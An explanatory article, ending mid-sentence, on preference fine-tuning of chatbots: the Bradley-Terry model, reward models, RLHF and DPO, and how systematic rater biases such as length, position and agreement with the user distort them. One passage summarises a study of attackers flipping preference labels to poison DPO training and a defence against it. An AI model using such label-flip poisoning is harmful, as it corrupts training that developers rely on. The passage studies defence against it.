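# Learning from Pairwise Human Comparisons When the Feedback Is Systematically Biased

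## How models learn from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in building a chatbot. By then the language model, a neural network that generates text, can already write fluent answers, and its developers want it to write the answers people find best. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person picks, and adjust the model to make responses like the picked ones more likely.

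Raters, the people who choose between responses, make mistakes. The usual training methods treat these mistakes as random error, which averages out over enough choices. Some mistakes don't average out, because raters consistently favor the response on one side of the screen, the longer response, or whatever an earlier item led them to expect. How these biases affect a trained model depends on the details of the standard method, which is based on one formula for how people choose.

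### Why raters compare rather than score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer. Response A is two sentences long: yes, if it thawed in the refrigerator, though the texture will suffer. Response B gives the same advice under three headings, after several paragraphs on kitchen hygiene. A rater compares the two and picks one. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often reduce these graded answers to only a winner and a loser before training.

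Raters compare responses rather than marking each one out of ten, mostly because people use the numbers differently, and one rater's seven is another's five. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human judgments of short video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the difference with fifteen experts on Chinese painting, split into three groups of five. Each expert both scored and compared the 50 paintings assigned to their group. On a scale where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores. The experts had made many more comparisons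 than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The study used paintings rather than chatbot answers, but art experts are not the only people who use rating scales unevenly.

Comparisons are limited because they have no zero point, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains. Two raters can make all the same choices even if one likes every option and the other likes none of them.

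Pairwise comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction. A formula for human choice should likewise make choices nearly random when two responses are close in quality and more consistent as the gap grows.

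### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a quality score $s$ and sets the probability that A wins against B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. If response A scores 0.4 higher than response B, then A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

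The same model looks simpler on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale the model is just subtraction:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B.$$

Gaps therefore add up along a chain. If A is 0.4 above B, and B is 0.4 above a third response, C, then A is 0.8 above C and beats it 69% of the time, even if no one compares the two directly. This additivity is nearly all there is to the model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive the formula, and one of the oldest assumes only that odds multiply along a chain.

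The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote the model down in 1928, to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a forerunner in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In his model, the perceived quality of each item varies from one occasion to the next following a normal curve, and the observer picks whichever item seems better at that moment. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve where Thurstone's uses the normal one, and the two usually give very similar fits.

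Statisticians estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the one that makes A win 60% of the time, $\log(60/40) \approx 0.405$. The standard error is about 0.2, so the data barely rule out a gap of zero. Ten thousand raters with the same split would reduce the standard error to about 0.02. With many items, statisticians estimate all the scores together. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so they also need a convention, usually that the scores sum to zero or that one item's score is zero.

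### Fitting a reward model

A chess player can keep a rating across many games, but a chatbot response rarely comes up twice, so a table of past scores would not help score the next response. A reward model solves this problem. It is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$, which serves as the quality score, even for responses that no rater has seen.

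Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and gave them, for each prompt, between four and nine responses to put in order. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded a far larger number of comparisons. The network itself was a language model that they had already fine-tuned on example answers, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They then trained it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

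$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again, with a minus sign. If the network puts A 0.4 above B, the loss is 0.51 when the rater picks A and 0.91 when the rater picks B. Each choice nudges the two scores apart in the direction of the winner, and the nudge is larger the less the network expected that outcome. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is exact: the only novelty over a textbook regression is that a large network supplies the scores.

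Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict raters' choices by splitting their raters into five groups and training on four at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the Bradley-Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same loss and notes that the comparisons now often come from AI judges instead of people.

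### From reward to policy

The reward model only grades. The next step changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy and which we can write as $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model as it stood before this step is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

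averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The expectation in it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one concentrates on responses that the old one would seldom have given. The penalty strength $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms.

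The penalty limits how far the policy can move because the reward model learned from a particular range of responses, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that, without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

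The policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For any prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

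The chicken example shows how strongly $\beta$ affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce A and B, and the reward model scores A 0.4 higher. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the policy produces A and B in a 60 to 40 split, the same as the raters' preferences. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 55, and when the policy produces one of the two, it produces A 98% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tried both values in their experiments, along with 0.05 and 5.

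Computing the solution directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The older method approximates the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole process, from comparisons to reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

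### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can run backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards appears there, both responses answer the same prompt, and so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

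$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss over the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so a response scores higher the more training has raised its probability above the reference level. $Z(x)$ can be dropped because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

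In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was competitive with PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but the derivation covers only exact solutions over all possible policies, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence as conditional. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, so any errors in how it describes raters affect both.

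### The assumption underneath

That account assumes that every comparison is a "noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap", as *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) puts it. In the chicken example, this means that the 40 raters who chose the long answer did so for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that headings look thorough and pull everyone toward B by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and that A is really 0.9 better. The split is still 60 to 40, and the fit still returns a quality gap of 0.4.

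To allow for careless raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was a coin flip, which caps the winning probability at 95% however large the gap. But a coin flip favours neither side, so this correction does not remove a consistent bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

Thurstone noticed a version of this problem in 1927. To pool the judgments of a whole group, he had to assume that perceived quality followed a bell curve across its members. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Checking for a bell curve would not reveal a prejudice that everyone shared equally, because such a prejudice moves the curve without changing its shape.

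Three fields have studied what happens when the assumption fails. Researchers in psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement, add terms to the choice formula to represent characteristics of the judge and the items. Those who study dueling bandits, learners that repeatedly choose two options to compare and see only which one wins, ask how such a learner should act when the reported winner may be wrong. Robust statisticians assume that some limited fraction of the data could be arbitrary and look for estimates that remain accurate despite this, without modelling the rater's error.

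## How systematic bias differs from random noise

Systematic bias is error that pushes choices in a consistent direction, whereas random noise has no consistent direction. Both produce wrong labels, and a single wrong label doesn't show which one caused it, so telling them apart takes many comparisons.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Averaging over more data reduces the noise term but not the bias term.

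### One pair, with noise and then with bias

Suppose that in the chicken example the short answer really is better, by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, so that raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose it 59.9% of the time. Now suppose that some labels flip, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. If every label has the same probability $\eta$ of flipping, a response that should win with probability $p$ wins with probability

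$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best-fitting DPO policy reproduces this shrunken preference, whose distance from 50% is multiplied by $1-2\eta$. With 20% of labels flipped, a lead of 9.9 points becomes 5.9, so the short answer wins 55.9% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.24 instead of 0.4. Strictly speaking, this shrinkage is also a bias in the estimate, because more data doesn't remove it. But as long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better response stays ahead, and more comparisons make its lead more certain.

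A bias enters the formula differently, as a term added to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (s_A - s_B) + b.$$

If raters add 0.6 for length, then $b=-0.6$ for the short answer. Its log-odds fall from 0.4 to $-0.2$ and it wins 45.0% of the time, so the preference is reversed. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the short answer would still get a majority about 14% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point. The estimate is then about ten standard errors below one half, so the short answer would almost never get a majority. In Kahneman's equation, the bias accounts for about 90% of the expected squared error at 100 comparisons and 99.9% at 10,000.

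Random flips at a constant rate shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, whereas the effect of a length bias depends on the pair. The bias reverses the preference when the shorter response is better by less than 0.6, so the preference for a shorter response that is better by 0.4 falls from 59.9% to 45.0%. When the longer response is better by 0.4, the bias exaggerates its lead, from 59.9% to 73.1%. When the lengths match, the bias has no effect. Loss functions that correct for random flips move preferences away from 50%, so a correction for 20% flips would change the biased 45.0% to 41.7%, further from the truth.

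Experiments with deliberately introduced label errors show the same contrast. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. The scaling trend from noiseless labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more samples. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped some labels in a public set of human comparisons, either at random or in a way that favoured shorter responses, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the result. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels by length, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that models label noise, ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO.

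Averaging does not remove a bias, even one that affects only some judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if a fraction $f$ of judgments shift by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$. If a fifth of the judgments shift by 15 percentage points, the total moves by 3 points, regardless of how many raters there are or how independently they work. Shared working conditions cause a separate problem because they correlate raters' errors, so each new rater adds less information. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The ten standard errors in the chicken example assume independent raters, so with a workforce like this the same 45.0% would be much less certain and just as far from the truth.

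### What a bias attaches to

The term $b$ has to depend on something, and what it depends on determines how a developer could detect or remove it.

| The bias attaches to | Example | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The slot on the screen | A rater favours the response on the left | Swap the two responses |
| An attribute of the response | A rater favours the longer response | Change the attribute and keep the quality |
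| The match between response and prompt | A rater favours answers that agree with the user | Keep the response and change the user's stated opinion |
| The rater | One rater favours formal English and another doesn't | Give the pair to someone else |
| The rater's recent history | A mediocre answer looks good after three bad ones | Show the same rater the pair after different items |

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) traces the observation of slot effects to 1969, and notes that many methods for noisy crowdsourced comparisons still assumed that errors were independent of the task's properties. Slot effects are the easiest biases to counter because the developer controls the layout.

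Attributes are harder to deal with because they stay with the response wherever it appears. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the responses people chose and those they rejected differ in how often they show features such as length, list structure, jargon and vagueness. A reward model can learn from that imbalance even if no rater cares about jargon as such. Ferrara and colleagues add attributes where bias does more obvious social harm, such as a dialect or a name that signals ethnicity.

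Unlike length or formatting, agreement with the user depends on the user as well as the response. "Yes, that's a sound plan" flatters one user and contradicts another, so counting words or headings will not detect agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict human preference.

Raters can also differ in how strongly these things sway them. The average effect across raters is the shared bias, and each rater's deviation from that average is their rater-specific bias. Kahneman uses the words differently. He told Nesterak that the noise he cares about most is variability between individuals, which includes stable differences between judges. Here those differences count as bias, because a rater's own bias doesn't average out however many pairs they judge.

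Biases caused by a rater's recent experiences can change within an afternoon. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain, such as from reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but acknowledge that they have not measured the effect in preference data.

### Taste, missing opinions and sabotage

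Raters can disagree, or choose the "wrong" response, without being biased. Some disagreements are real differences in taste or values. To record such differences for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models, often about controversial subjects, and to score the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, and more educated people lower ones. The pattern was systematic, although traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included.

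A consistent pattern in human comparisons is a bias only if it departs from a standard of quality. Kahneman similarly defines noise as *unwanted* variability, since nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. The comparisons don't supply a standard of quality, so they can't show on their own whether a preference for length is an error.

Other answers come from people who have no opinion. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes, and political scientists have studied them since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question were almost unrelated from one interview to the next. Non-attitudes add noise to comparison data if raters choose at random, and bias if they tend to favor the same kind of answer. Suppose that 40% of raters have no view about the chicken answers. If they toss a coin, the short answer wins 55.9% of the time, the same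 as with 20% random flips, because a coin toss is wrong half the time. If they all pick the longer answer because it looks like more work, the short answer wins only 35.9% of the time.

Sabotage differs from systematic bias because an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang et al., 2026) studies an attacker who reverses a limited number of labels. Some reversals would distort training more than others, and the paper's simplest defence calculates how much damage each could do and drops the pairs with the highest values. That makes sense when the attacker can reverse only a few labels, but a length bias can influence every pair whose responses differ in length, so dropping a few pairs would leave most of the bias in place.

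### What consistency checks find

If some answers are empty or unstable, an obvious remedy is to ask people twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried this with existing data in *Position*, which argues that preference data may not reflect genuine preferences. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where the same person had scored identical or similar items, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. Both datasets contain scores rather than pairwise choices, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

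In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The researchers sorted by hand the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgments people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. This sorting depends on the researchers' judgment of which subjects people could plausibly have opinions about.

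PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the comparison there used prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs judged equivalent, 16.7% of the observations differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

Their most quoted result is that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. They measured consistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the variation in random sets of prompts scored by the same rater. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves' averages should have been about equal.

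Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is probably too high. In their appendix's simulation, which draws five raters per prompt, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) change when only consistent raters take part, and 11 change when only inconsistent raters do. The reported figure seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%. The 13.2 points are likewise the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, and dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Verdicts were also easy to flip because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts.

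The consistency measure also has a weakness, because it compares scores for prompts that share a theme but can differ in severity. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore look less consistent than one who reacts to the theme as a whole. The result is good evidence that the two groups judge differently and that filtering would favour one group's standards, but it doesn't show whose standards are better.

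Even a perfect measure of consistency would not detect a rater who makes the same mistake every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this for people who interpret the instructions differently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may apply that reading to every item and pass every retest. A bias toward length can also make a rater more consistent. An unbiased rater who judges the chicken answers twice, deciding afresh each time, gives the same verdict 52% of the time, because the answers are close in quality. A rater who adds 3 for length picks the long answer 93% of the time and repeats the verdict 87% of the time. Two raters with that bias also agree with each other 87% of the time, so a developer who keeps only the raters with the highest agreement may be selecting for the bias.

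Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgments whose correct answer is unknown to a shooting target seen from behind. A viewer can see how widely the shots scattered, but not how far they landed from the bull's-eye. A check can reveal a bias only if it changes the feature that triggers the bias. Swapping the positions of two responses reveals a rater who always picks the left one, because that rater then picks the other response. It doesn't reveal a preference for length, because the longer response is still longer after the swap.

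## What comparison data can reveal about a bias

Comparison data can reveal some biases but not others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would predict different data. When two values predict the same data, collecting more comparisons can't show which is correct, and this limits every method for correcting biased votes.

### Position effects and differences between raters

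Suppose response A is better than response B by $g$ in log-odds, and raters add $p$ to the log-odds of whichever response is on the left. The log-odds that A wins are then $g+p$ when A is on the left and $g-p$ when it is on the right. If $g=0.4$ and $p=0.3$, A wins 66.8% of the time on the left and 52.5% on the right. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality gap $g$, and half their difference is the position effect $p$.

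The developer can detect a position effect without showing every pair twice. If a coin toss decides which response goes on the left, neither side gets better responses on average, so a left-hand win rate that settles away from 50% reveals the effect. The effect can be identifiable even when each pair has a fixed layout. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named response is always on the left. Adding the three log-odds of the left response winning cancels the quality scores and leaves $3p$, three times the position effect.

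Length is different because A's length minus B's, plus B's minus C's, plus C's minus A's, is zero. In the same sum, the effect of length therefore cancels along with the quality scores, leaving no trace in the cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states the general rule that item scores can absorb any property an item keeps in all its comparisons, while properties that vary between comparisons help to separate an item's merit from other influences.

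The layout must vary, though. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states the condition using a matrix with one row per comparison and one column for each item and each extra factor. The model is identifiable if, once one item's score is fixed at zero, no column is a combination of the others. A developer who compares a new chatbot with an old one and always puts the new one on the left violates this condition, because the columns for "left" and "new" are the same. Swapping the sides in some comparisons fixes this. Changing the layout can't fix the problem for length, because the length column is always a combination of the item columns.

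Comparison data can reveal differences between raters' biases because two raters who judge the same pair face the same quality gap. If one picks the longer response 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5) and the other picks it 75% of the time (log-odds of 1.1), the second rater's bias toward length is 0.6 larger in log-odds, regardless of the responses' quality. Two raters who have no pairs in common can still be compared if a third rater shares a pair with each of them. In practice, a rater votes on a given pair only once, so estimating these differences requires many pairs and a model of the quality gaps.

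### A bias that all raters share

Suppose raters compare a long answer and a short one that are otherwise equally good. If length is worth 0.5, perhaps because the extra detail is useful, and the raters are fair, the long answer wins 62% of the time. It also wins 62% of the time if length is worth nothing but every rater adds 0.5 for it.

Ferrara and colleagues prove exactly how far this ambiguity extends. For a given prompt, let $r(y)$ be the quality of response $y$, and let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if the response is long and 0 if it is short. Rater $k$ adds a bias $\theta_k$ to long responses, so the log-odds that this rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ are

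$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)+\theta_k\big(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)\big).$$

Now add a constant $c$ to the quality of every long response, and subtract $c$ from every rater's bias. The log-odds become

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)+c\big(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)\big)+(\theta_k-c)\big(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)\big).$$

The two terms in $c$ cancel and leave the original expression. Every rater makes every choice with the same probability as before, so no number of votes can reveal $c$.

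The second half of the proof shows that nothing else about the biases is ambiguous. Take any two sets of values that give the same log-odds for every judgment, and write $dr$ and $d\theta_k$ for the differences between them. For every pair that rater $k$ judged,

$$dr(y_1)-dr(y_2)=-\,d\theta_k\big(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)\big).$$

If one response is long and the other short, the bracket on the right is 1 or −1. The left side is the same for every rater, so all the raters who judged this pair must have the same $d\theta_k$. Raters who share such pairs, directly or through a chain of other raters, therefore all have the same value, which we can call $-c$. Substituting this value back into the equation shows that $dr-c\,\delta$ is equal for the two responses in every pair. So the quality scores can change only by $c$ for long responses, plus any amount that is the same for both responses in a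 pair. Ordinary DPO can't detect that shared amount either.

The result also applies to fitted values, because all the best fits to a set of votes assign the same probabilities. It requires the chains to connect all the raters, which random assignment of pairs normally ensures. If they don't, each connected group has its own unknown constant.

Each rater's bias consists of the shared bias and a rater-specific part. The votes determine the rater-specific parts but not the shared bias. In the table below, two raters compare the same two answers in three worlds.

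| What length is worth | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | First rater picks the long answer | Second rater picks the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 62% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 62% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 62% | 75% |

The second rater's bias is 0.6 larger in every row, but we still can't tell whether length makes an answer better or worse. Comparing more answers of the same length wouldn't help, because it would only rank long answers against each other and short answers against each other. We still wouldn't know how much better or worse the long answers are than the short ones.

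The best policy differs between the two worlds. Moving $c$ from the bias into the reward multiplies that policy's odds of writing the long version by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $c=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. Ordinary DPO treats the whole effect of length as quality, as in the first world. A developer who estimates that effect and subtracts all of it assumes the second world, where it is all bias. Both assumptions fit the votes equally well, and each further attribute adds another constant that the votes can't determine.

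### Whether length sways raters, and whether it should

To measure how much length affects votes, an experimenter can make a response longer, keep everything else the same, and ask people to choose between the two versions. The log-odds that rater $k$ chooses the longer version are then the value of length plus $\theta_k$. The experiment measures this sum but doesn't separate its two terms.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes such edits for five attributes, including length and jargon. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one attribute, then rewrote the result to remove that attribute. People compared the two rewritten versions, so side effects of rewriting were likely to affect both. The researchers collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per attribute.

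The edits help separate the effects of attributes that occur together in ordinary data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the correlation between the strengthened attributes and people's choices was slightly negative, averaging −0.12 across the five attributes. The two sets of comparisons differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that some of the attributes' apparent appeal came from whatever accompanied them. The researchers lengthened answers with redundant phrases, so they measured the effect of padding, which could differ from that of useful detail.

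Even a perfect edit cannot show whether length should affect the vote. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges this problem. Thorough answers with evidence are naturally longer, and some users ask for more detail, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

Deciding whether an influence on people's votes is a bias requires a standard other than the votes themselves, such as whether an answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.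 When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation got 17.2% of the questions right, fewer than those who saw no explanation. If explanations are meant to help people judge correctness, their influence in these experiments was partly a bias. But explanations have other purposes, such as teaching, and the studies measured confidence and reliance rather than choices between responses.

Without an experiment, inferring causes from existing votes takes assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adapt three standard ones to comparisons:

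- Consistency: the recorded vote is the one the rater would give to that prompt and pair.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a rater sees and how the rater votes.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the average vote on a pair shows how people would vote if the experimenter assigned them that pair, and the log-odds of that average give the difference in reward. Real data can't satisfy positivity literally, because raters see only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features can appear.

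Chatbot data often violate unconfoundedness because the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. For example, doctors may ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. The votes on those answers would then reflect doctors' preference for jargon, and a model trained on them could wrongly apply that preference to everyone. Assigning prompts to judges at random prevents this confounding.

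Strongly correlated features make a reward hard to learn accurately, even when it can be identified in principle. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated votes from a known reward that combined truthfulness and instruction-following, then tested reward models on responses where the two features were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. In UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used, the correlation is 0.63.

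These conditions can all hold whether length is really worth 0.5 or raters add 0.5 for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions separate what causes the votes from what only coincides with them. A bias that the raters share is one of the causes, so the identified reward includes it.

### Inferring what irrational people want

The same problem affects any attempt to infer what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a rater picks the short chicken answer 60% of the time. The rater may prefer it and usually act on that preference, prefer the long answer but usually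 choose against that preference, or have no preference and pick the short one more often out of habit.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the contrived ones if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The explanation that a person wants nothing and simply behaves as observed needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so an explanation in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture.

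Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. Alice may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals both lead her to call. People who watch Alice in everyday life would usually guess her goal correctly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these guesses rely on shared assumptions about what people want and what counts as rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

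The result is much more pessimistic than the theorem about length because it allows any planner. Ferrara and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that bias only adds a constant for each declared attribute. This reduces the unknown from the entire reward to one number per attribute, but these are assumptions about how people err and may be wrong.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the assumed model of a person affect the reward a learner infers from that person's actions. Its first theorem shows that however close the assumed model is to the person's real behaviour, there is a case where the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The case is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the learner observed.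 It also requires a continuous range of actions, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a rater choosing between two responses.

Their second theorem is more hopeful. It assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $\kappa$ (a condition called strong log-concavity). Then

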